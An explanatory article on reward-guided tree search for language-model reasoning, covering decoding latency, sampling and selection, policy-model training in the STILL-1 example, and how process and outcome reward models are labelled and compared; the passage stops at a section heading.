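# Reward-guided tree search for language-model reasoning and its latency cost

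## How a language model answers, and what search adds

Reward-guided tree search is a method for solving problems with a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The language model generates several possible next steps of a solution, a second model scores them, and a search algorithm selects which partial solutions to continue. The method is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation at the time of answering to improve the answer. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics, code and planning, where a program can often check the final result. The search increases latency, the time from a request to its finished answer, because the language model generates a lot of text that the user never sees.

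### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. From everything written so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, write as

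P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In this procedure, the model never changes or removes a token it has written, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

Each token also gets a roughly fixed amount of computation, so it helps to have the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: evaluate (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression equals 1 for any x that does not make a denominator zero, yet GPT-4o and Claude, strong models of the time, never got it right when they answered straight away. A model that works step by step can factor the numerator and denominator, cancel to get (x + 1)/x − 1/x, and simplify that to 1.

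A longer chain of steps is more likely to contain an error. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and no error is repaired, then all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the task length instead, and find that a model with success rate s can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that is right 99 percent of the time per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent increases that length to about 693 steps.

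The same arithmetic underlies a well-known pessimistic argument that a 1 percent error rate per token leaves a language model's 100-token answer correct only 37 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects this argument because most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, the risk of error is concentrated in a few key tokens, and models routinely correct themselves midway. That seems right about tokens, but it does little to weaken the argument for reasoning steps, because choosing how to approach a problem is the kind of key decision where that risk is concentrated.

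In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave the game to GPT-4 in *Tree of Thoughts*, about 60 percent of its chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step. For example, with 4, 9, 10 and 13, an attempt that starts with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

Newer models learn to write a long chain of thought, a continuous text in which they try, check and revise ideas before answering. They recover from errors more often, though researchers dispute how much more. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that final accuracy on competition problems fell by 40 percent on average when the first stretch of reasoning pointed to a wrong answer. A hard problem could cause both the bad start and the wrong final answer, so they also planted errors.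 They started the model with a sound line of reasoning in one condition, and with the same text but the answer shifted by 1 or 10 in the other. The shift reduced accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3-8B, both small reasoning models. This is a harsh test, because a nearly complete solution with a wrong number is more likely to mislead the model than an ordinary slip in the first line.

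Sinha and colleagues got a more encouraging result on a different task, keeping a running sum over many turns of a conversation. Ordinary models made more mistakes once their earlier turns contained mistakes, but models that reason at length before each answer did not. The results may disagree because the errors in this task were in past answers rather than in the chain of thought itself.

### Reading in parallel, writing in series

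A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so a GPU, a chip built for parallel arithmetic, can process them together. In decode, the model writes the answer and must finish each token before starting the next. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) also counts the time a request waits for the scheduler, so latency is the sum of waiting, prefill and decode. According to Kwon and colleagues, decode accounts for most of the latency of a single request.

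Decode would be slower still if the model had to reprocess the whole text for each new token. It avoids this with the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer (the part of the network that lets a token draw on earlier ones) computes two vectors, a key and a value, and the server keeps them in memory for later use. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size per token as

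2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For a typical model of 70 billion parameters, the key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. A text of 32,000 tokens needs about 10 GiB, and a hundred such texts at once need almost 1 TiB, far more than one GPU holds.

The cache saves computation, but the GPU must still read all of it from memory, along with the model's weights, to generate each token. It does relatively little arithmetic with this data, so memory speed limits generation speed. Generating an answer of T tokens from a prompt of S tokens requires reading TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions in total. Once the answer is much longer than the prompt, doubling its length nearly quadruples the cache traffic.

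A server can generate many texts at once, because one pass over the weights can produce the next token for each of them. This raises throughput, the number of tokens the server generates per second, without reducing the number of serial steps each text needs. Ten continuations generated together therefore take much less time than ten generated one after another. Continuations of the same partial solution can also share the cache of their common beginning. Kwon and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 55 percent from such sharing in beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest scores.

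Scoring text is faster than writing it, at least when the scoring model only has to read the finished text and return a number, because reading is prefill work. Liao and colleagues estimate that scoring a short first step takes about as long as generating one token.

### Many answers instead of one

The simplest way to use more computation is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and pick one of the answers. A majority vote returns the most frequent answer. It needs no second model, but it works only when separate attempts can give the same answer, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not proofs. Best-of-N uses a reward model, which scores a full or partial solution. The language model samples N complete solutions S¹, …, Sᴺ to a question q, and the reward model v gives each a score v(q, Sⁱ). Best-of-N returns the solution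 with the highest score.

A third quantity, pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. It is the highest accuracy that any method of picking one of those N solutions can reach. Computing it requires knowing the correct answers, so it isn't itself a way of answering problems.

Majority voting can fall well short of that ceiling. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-OAI, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A single answer was correct 54.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote over ten answers was correct 62.3 percent of the time. At least one of the ten answers was correct on 79.1 percent of problems (pass@10), so on about one problem in six the model produced a correct answer but the vote selected a wrong one.

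Drawing more samples widens the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a Llama model of similar size went from a pass@N of 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement with majority voting or reward models was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. In *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) express the chance of a correct result as the chance of generating a correct solution times the chance of selecting it. Extra samples raise the first factor but tend to lower the second.

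Xiang and colleagues point out that independent sampling is also wasteful. The model writes every solution to the end, even those that went wrong in the first line, and it may derive the same correct opening repeatedly.

### Reasoning as a tree

The model would avoid this waste if it could drop an attempt as soon as it goes wrong and resume from any earlier point that still looks good. Xiang and colleagues observe that these two operations are enough to build any tree search.

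Answering a question step by step can be modeled as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions one after another. The state is the question and the steps written so far, Sₜ = (q, s₁, …, sₜ). An action is the next step, sₜ₊₁, and appending it to the text gives the new state. The reward is 1 for a correct final solution and 0 otherwise. Each state is a node of the search tree, and the different next steps from that state are its branches.

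When rewards are only 1 or 0, the average reward from continuing at a node equals the probability of ending with a correct answer. This probability is the value of the partial solution. A search would ideally use the exact value at every node, but the value can't be read directly from the text, so the search uses estimates.

The designer chooses how much text counts as one reasoning step. Yao and colleagues advise making a step small enough that the model can produce varied candidates and big enough to judge. In the Game of 24, they used one equation per step. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24. At each level, GPT-4 proposed possible equations and rated each as sure, maybe or impossible, and the search kept the best five.

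The tree search solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games, against 4 percent for a single chain of thought. Even counting a game as solved if any of 100 independent attempts succeeded (pass@100), chain of thought reached only 49 percent. Independent attempts would presumably find the missing solutions given enough samples, so the tree search's advantage is efficiency. The game also suits the method unusually well, because it is often easy to tell from the remaining numbers whether a position is hopeless. Judging positions added computation, since GPT-4 rated every candidate three times.

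A reward-guided search divides this work among a policy model, a reward model and a search algorithm. The policy model is a language model that receives a partial solution from the search algorithm and writes several candidate next steps. The search algorithm adds these steps to the tree and sends them to the reward model for scoring, either as they are or after the policy model has continued each one to a complete solution, called a rollout. The search algorithm then uses the scores gathered so far to choose the next partial solution to extend. When the budget runs out, it returns a finished solution. The search does not change the weights of either model, although the teams that build such systems usually train both beforehand.

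Accurate scores matter more as the tree gets deeper. Gan and colleagues derive an upper bound on success for a search that samples k candidates at each of L steps and selects a correct one with probability ε. This bound is (kε)ᴸ times the bound for a single chain. The search can help only if ε is greater than 1/k, roughly the probability of choosing correctly at random, and any shortfall compounds with every step.

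### From board games to o1

The idea of solving problems by searching a tree of partial solutions goes back to the work of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s. The direct precedent for language-model search is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero. Both combine a neural network that suggests promising moves, a learned estimate of who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly picks a promising node, extends it, estimates its value and updates the nodes above it. These three parts correspond to the policy model, reward model and search algorithm in language-model search. The parallel is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a system solving a new mathematics problem usually has no equivalent way to check its answer.

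*Tree of Thoughts* applied tree search to language models in May 2023. The same month, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, which used MCTS. One language model both proposed actions and predicted the result of each. The system solved an average of 64 percent of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, while a plain chain of thought solved almost none. Neither system trained a separate reward model. Both relied largely on the language model's own judgment, though Reasoning via Planning also used simple rules, such as counting how many blocks were already in place.

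Interest grew sharply after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long internal chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but it did not disclose the method. Many outside groups guessed that it was something like AlphaGo. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) released *OpenR*, open software that combined a policy model, guided search and a process reward model, which is trained to score each intermediate step. They reported an improvement of about 10 percent on mathematics problems. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) instead used reasoning trees to produce training examples of long thought. By December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) had set out a roadmap to o1 with four parts: policy initialization, reward design, search and learning. These were all outside reconstructions,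 and OpenAI had not said that o1 used tree search.

In November 2024, Jiang and colleagues at Renmin University of China, with partners at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the company Baichuan AI, reported their own attempt, STILL-1. It builds both its policy model and its reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and searches for solutions to mathematics problems with a variant of MCTS. STILL-1 is a good running example because the group documented its choices for all three components in detail and set the method aside a month later.

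## How the policy model proposes steps

At each node the search extends, the policy model writes several candidate steps. In STILL-1's comparison of search algorithms, it wrote three. A program has to detect where each step ends, and the candidates have to differ enough for the reward model's selection among them to matter.

### Tokens, sentences and logical steps

The smallest possible step is a single token. A token-level tree can in principle contain every text the model could write, but it is very deep, and deeper trees take more compute to search because a tree with w branches at each node and d levels has wᵈ complete paths. Longer steps, such as sentences, make the tree shallower, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the search samples a few and ignores the rest.

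*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) used both kinds of tree. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, each node was a sentence, with at most 6 branches per node and 8 levels, which allows about 1.7 million paths. For writing text that people would prefer, a task without natural steps, each node was a token, with up to 50 branches per node and 64 levels. This allows about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ paths, even though the text is no longer than a short paragraph. In the sentence-level trees, the candidates at a node stay fixed once the search has expanded it, so a tree with six branches per node misses a correct step that the model would have written only on its seventh try.

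Steps can also vary in length. In *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat a node as a run of tokens that continues until a termination function ends it, so a node can be a few tokens or several sentences long. In the coarsest systems, every node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that finer steps allow more flexible guidance but increase branching and computation, while coarser steps keep the tree small but make the feedback less precise.

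Direct comparisons of node sizes are rare. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used trees to train models that answer questions in several rounds of action. On questions that combine several facts, it reports an average score of 36.8 when each node was a whole round and 22.2 when nodes were tokens or sentences. On simpler questions, the scores were closer, at 50.0 and 46.2. The researchers had to build the token-level version themselves, and they used the trees for training, so this is indirect evidence about search at answering time.

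Jiang and colleagues chose the complete logical step for STILL-1, because one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences.

### Marking where a step ends

A blank line usually marks the end of a step. In the beam search of *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, the policy model writes four candidate next steps for each partial solution, ending each at a blank line, and the search runs for at most 20 steps.

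How well splitting at blank lines works depends on how the model formats its text. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) reports that blank lines divide the solutions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B into about 16 steps of 77 tokens each, which is roughly what a person would call a step. The same rule divides the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of thought, into a median of 174 fragments with a median length of 22 tokens. A tree built on those fragments would be about ten times as deep.

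Splitting solutions at blank lines may produce steps that are too small, even for ordinary mathematics models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tracked a reward model's scores along solutions and found that more than half of the changes over two steps were below 1 percent of the score range. They conclude that the steps are too small to be meaningful, although an insensitive reward model would produce the same pattern.

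Researchers have tried to place step boundaries more intelligently. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) puts them at tokens to which the model gave a low probability, on the theory that these mark decisions. This suits search because a branch is useful only where the model could plausibly have continued differently. But *Believe Your Model* (2026), which used steps to monitor a model's confidence, found that splitting at uncertain tokens made the steps far too short and that splitting by paragraph worked better. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, let a language model decide at each sentence end or line break whether a step is complete. Each decision takes only one token, but they apply the method to finished solutions, whereas a search has to stop the model at the end of each step as it writes.

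Paragraphs are still a reasonable default unit for a step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82.2 percent of the paragraphs in long chains of thought contained only one kind of reasoning. Splitting a sample of the texts into sentences instead raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3. *TRACES* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed definition of a step.

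STILL-1 trains the policy model to label its own steps, so there is no need to guess where each one begins and ends. Each solution restates the problem, then works through numbered steps, each with a short title and a detailed calculation, and gives the final answer in a box.

### Training the policy model

To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this format, Jiang and colleagues gave a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, one worked example and had it solve problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and fine-tuned the small model on about 10,000 of the rest.

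The format seems to contribute little. When the small model was trained on solutions it had written itself, it scored 46.5 percent on MATH-OAI, slightly below its 48.2 percent before training. When it was trained on solutions from the 72-billion-parameter model, it scored 54.7 percent, and solutions from a general-purpose model of the same size worked just as well. So most of the gain probably comes from imitating a stronger model. Increasing the data to as many as 40,000 solutions brought smaller and smaller gains, sometimes losses, and hardly changed pass@N.

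Pass@N can even fall when a model's typical answer improves. On College Math, another of the four test sets, training on the larger model's solutions raised single-answer accuracy to 34.0 percent, from 31.1 percent with the small model's own solutions, but lowered pass@10 from 50.1 to 45.0 percent. This is only one test set, but it is a warning for anyone training a policy for search that the model may solve fewer problems in ten tries.

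The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the better one becomes more probable relative to the worse one. For a problem q with a correct solution s⁺ and an incorrect solution s⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(s⁺ | q) / π_ref(s⁺ | q)] − β log [π(s⁻ | q) / π_ref(s⁻ | q)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a solution, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as s⁺ becomes more likely relative to s⁻. Because it depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even while the correct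 solution becomes less likely, provided the incorrect one's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss also compares whole solutions, so it doesn't identify which step went wrong.

To build the pairs, the group sampled several solutions per problem and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect ones. For each problem, they paired the correct solution that had the highest reward score with the highest-scoring incorrect one. A wrong solution that scores well is usually nearly right, which makes the contrast more informative.

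After one round of DPO, accuracy on MATH-OAI rose from 54.7 to 58.3 percent. With randomly chosen pairs it was 54.4 percent, no better than before DPO, so the gain came from how the pairs were chosen. But accuracy fell on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, from 40.5 percent after format training to 38.5 after the first round and 36.3 after the second.

### Getting candidates that differ

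The policy model writes all the candidates at a node from the same text, so any variety has to come from the random choice of tokens. Temperature controls how random that choice is. The model computes a number zᵢ for each possible next token i, and with temperature T the probability of the token is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so three candidates would be identical. Suppose that at T = 1 a step can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. All three candidates then begin the same way 73 percent of the time. This rises to 96 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 44 percent at T = 2.

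Higher temperatures also produce more mistakes. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this for four models by drawing about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak, either at zero, when the model's most likely answer was already right, or at a positive temperature that varied by question.

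This suggests mixing temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report that small Qwen3 models solved 7.3 percentage points more problems when sampled at many temperatures than at one. Much of this gain could come from the extra samples, since each temperature got 1,024. But on the AIME 2025 competition, 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no problems that 1,024 had not, while spreading samples over temperatures solved two more of the thirty problems (6.67 points).

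Some of these differences may be luck. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, about one in seven sets of 1,024 attempts would still contain no successes. Orly and colleagues calculated that the best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10 percent at some sample sizes, but much of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples. The smaller advantage looks like the safer estimate. Both groups sampled complete solutions, so neither result shows which temperature suits individual steps in a tree search.

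Candidates can also use different words for the same idea. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which two candidate steps are differently worded versions of the same question, how many pages Julie read yesterday. An ordinary search builds a subtree under each and does the same reasoning twice. *Agent Alpha* (2026) describes the result as a tree that grows without covering more possibilities.

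In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the continuations from the same node are. They ran beam search on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 20 candidates per node, and compared the continuations using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical direction. Solutions to the same word problem will have similar embeddings anyway, so this number alone proves little. Nodes with more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5, which is stronger evidence that the candidates are redundant. However, GSM8K is easy, and continuations ought to agree on easy problems.

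The simplest remedy for duplicate candidates is to drop exact copies, as Feng and colleagues do. Tian and colleagues also merge near-duplicates, which they detect by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other or by asking a language model. *Agent Alpha* has the model write candidates one at a time and keeps only those that differ from the ones already in the tree, so a node with only one sensible continuation gets fewer branches.

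A more direct approach, used by Aichberger and colleagues, is to show the model a step from a failed solution and ask for one based on a fundamentally different strategy. On MATH-500, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this recovered 170 problems that the model had first got wrong, compared with 148 when it resampled the same steps. However, the prompt also contained the correct answer, which would not be available in a search on a new problem. Without the answer, the method recovered 158 problems.

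### What a better selector could gain, and what it could not

Good candidates help only if the system recognises them. The results of Jiang and colleagues for the policy model after format training show how much a majority vote misses:

| Test set | Single answer | Majority vote of 10 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-OAI | 54.7% | 62.3% | 79.1% |
| GSM-Hard | 40.5% | 41.6% | 59.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.8% | 25.1% | 42.4% |
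| College Math | 34.0% | 35.6% | 45.0% |

The gap on MATH-OAI also appears on the other three test sets, where a perfect selector would score 9 to 18 points higher than voting. On GSM-Hard, voting is barely better than taking a single answer, although at least one of the ten sampled answers is correct for almost three in five problems. These gaps somewhat overstate the room for improvement, because pass@10 also counts correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning.

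A selector can only choose a solution that is among the candidates. If the model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is close to kq when kq is small. For example, if q is 0.001, ten attempts produce a correct solution only about 1 percent of the time.

Tree search can do much better than a single attempt when the difficulty is spread over several steps. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a 10 percent chance of appearing. A single attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of containing all three. If the search draws ten candidates at each step and always selects the right one when it appears, it succeeds with probability (1 − 0.9¹⁰)³, or about 28 percent. But if the policy model has practically no chance of proposing one of the three steps, the search will almost always fail, however good its reward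 model is.

Such problems exist, at least for small models. In the AIME experiment of Wu and colleagues, the model produced a few new correct answers as the samples increased from 1,024 to 13,312, but a check of its reasoning with GPT-5 showed that it had guessed them. To solve such problems, the developer has to change what the policy model proposes, through training or a different prompt. Aichberger and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and recovered problems, some of which the same model had failed to solve in 1,024 ordinary attempts.

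## How the reward model scores partial solutions

The reward model scores each candidate, usually before there is a final answer to check. Two well-trained reward models can give the same partial solution very different scores, because one may have learned to predict whether the steps so far are correct, while the other learned to predict whether they will lead to the right answer.

### Whole solutions and single steps

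An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from complete solutions, each with a label y that is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss of the model's score r, a number between 0 and 1:

L = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

A correct solution with a score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. Over many similar solutions, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction that are correct, so a well-trained model's score approximates the probability that a solution is correct.

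A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on every step, and its loss is the same expression summed over the steps. These labels show where a solution went wrong, but they are much harder to get than an ORM's labels, which require only the answer key.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a hand-picked example from a Hungarian school exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term is therefore 0, the common difference is −3 and the 13th term is −18. One attempt gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The ORM scored this attempt 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. The PRM scored the faulty step 0.53 and later steps 0.38, while the published step scores for the correct attempt were all 0.85 or higher.

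The advantage of PRMs over ORMs, measured over whole test sets, varies a lot. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that a PRM was much better than an ORM at picking correct solutions to competition problems, and that the gap grew with the number of candidates. The two models had different training data, so the OpenAI team repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of humans. Training on step labels still gave better results at every data size. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, the PRM led on the harder test set by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points with three large policy models, but by only 0.9 points with the smaller Mistral-7B. After reinforcement learning improved Mistral-7B, the PRM was 0.2 points behind the ORM.

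Later results show a smaller gap between PRMs and ORMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets. The Qwen team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for an ORM of the same size. The two models differ in more than their labels, but the results suggest that a good ORM is competitive with a PRM when the solutions are complete.

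Both kinds of reward model can produce a score in two ways. A discriminative reward model replaces the language model's next-token prediction with a small layer that converts its internal state into a score. A generative reward model still predicts tokens. It receives a question such as "Is this solution correct?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes".

### A correct step can be a dead end

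In the earlier Game of 24 example, the opening step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic but makes 24 impossible to reach. A model that scores correctness should rate this step highly, while one that estimates value should rate it near zero. Conversely, a partial solution that contains an error can have a high value if the policy model usually corrects it.

Zhang and colleagues use "process reward model" only for models that score correctness and call the others value models, but many papers call both process reward models. Human labelling rules can also mix the two meanings. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first step that either contained incorrect reasoning or made the correct solution unreachable without revising that step. The move 4 + 9 would fail only the second criterion.

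A search needs to estimate value, meaning how likely a partial solution is to lead to the right answer, because it often has to choose between partial solutions that are all correct so far. Zhang and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) to guide a simple search, in which the policy model wrote eight candidates for each step and the search kept the one with the highest score. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this averaged 66.6 percent over the seven test sets, practically the same as letting the outcome reward model (ORM) choose among eight finished solutions (66.5 percent). They suggest that the step that looks best may not lead to the answer and that value models would suit search better. But they did not test a value model in that search, and its inability to go back after a bad choice could explain the result equally well.

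Value has the drawback of depending on the policy model. The same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.1 under a weak one. A value estimate learned from one policy model can therefore misdirect a search that uses another.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

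The labels stop at the first wrong step. This keeps the work manageable because judging a solution without an answer key already means looking for its first mistake. The team preferred to show labelers wrong solutions that its current best PRM scored highly, because each was certain to contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. In the small-model simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

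People who can check competition mathematics are expensive, which is why most later teams generated their labels automatically.

### Labels from rollouts

In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. They label each step without human annotators. A language model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares the answers with the answer key.

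Suppose the completer writes eight rollouts from a step and three reach the correct answer. The soft label is the share that succeeded, 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label is 1 because at least one succeeded.

The soft label is a direct but rough estimate of value. With three successes in eight rollouts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true chance of success runs from about 0.09 to 0.76. The hard label shows only whether at least one rollout succeeded. If each rollout succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸, which is 0.977 for q = 0.375 and practically 1 for q = 0.9. A reward model that learned hard labels perfectly would therefore give nearly the same score to these two partial solutions, even though a rollout from the second is more than twice as likely to succeed.

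Experiments have nevertheless tended to favour hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that hard labels were better by 0.3 points at choosing among eight solutions and by 1.6 points at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger advantage after removing unreliable examples, and they got the best results by counting a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeded. These tests measured how well the models choose among finished solutions and locate mistakes. The information that hard labels discard could matter more in tree search, which has to rank unfinished solutions.

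Labelling every step also takes a lot of compute. A solution of 16 steps with eight rollouts per step needs 128 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution, and if no rollout succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. Otherwise the search moves to the second half. Four such tests, or 32 rollouts, are enough for 16 steps. *SCOPE* measured a smaller reduction in practice, with binary search taking about half as many GPU hours as labelling every step.

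### How rollout labels go wrong

A wrong step can get a hard label of 1 if the completer corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by chance in even one rollout. Suppose this happens in 5 percent of rollouts. The step then gets the wrong label 19 percent of the time with four rollouts, 34 percent with eight, and 81 percent with 32, so adding rollouts makes the label less reliable. Wang and colleagues observed this effect when they checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human labels.

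A correct step can also be labeled wrong when the problem is hard. If the completer can finish the solution only 5 percent of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66 percent of cases and the step gets a 0. Soft labels reduce this problem, but they still give a correct step on a hard problem a low score, because they measure the chance of reaching the right answer rather than whether the step is correct.

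Rollout labels seem to be less accurate on harder problems. In *SPARE* (2025), they were 87.3 percent accurate on grade-school problems and 76.4 percent on competition problems, although the hand-checked samples were small (30 and 56 examples). Accuracy also depends on the completer. *Athena* (2025), which deals with reasoning about images and text, reports 78.2 percent accuracy with a weak completer and 83.4 percent with a strong one. Keeping only the steps that both completers labeled the same way raised accuracy to 94.1 percent.

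### Labels from a judge

A language model can also label the steps. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to analyse each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error. They then trained reward models of the same size on labels from the three sources and gave them two tests. The first was to choose among eight solutions. The second, ProcessBench, was to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and error-free solutions.

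| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues explain that policy models often reach correct answers through faulty steps. A reward model that catches these faults will reject some of the correct answers and score lower on a test that counts only answers. This explanation makes sense, but the differences in the first column of results are at most one point, and a majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three models. The differences in error-finding are much larger and more convincing.

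Low F1 scores are not necessarily a defect in a model that guides a search. On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained model accepted only 41.3 percent of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1 percent for the judge-trained one. A model that had learned value would behave this way, because even a flawless start to an olympiad problem usually ends in failure. But a model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data accepted 93.8 percent of the sound solutions and caught only 7.4 percent of the flawed ones, so bad labels explain at least some of the low scores.

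To fix this, the Qwen team combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge located the error in the same place. This filter kept about 40 percent of the data, and a model trained on that subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, trained with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6 percent, finally beating the majority vote.

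Outside mathematics, *PRO-Step* (2026) used a judge to label the steps of models that look up information to answer questions. The researchers checked 50 complete solutions by hand, and their step labels matched the judge's 84 percent of the time. For proofs, which may have no final answer to compare, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases the step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

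### From step scores to one score

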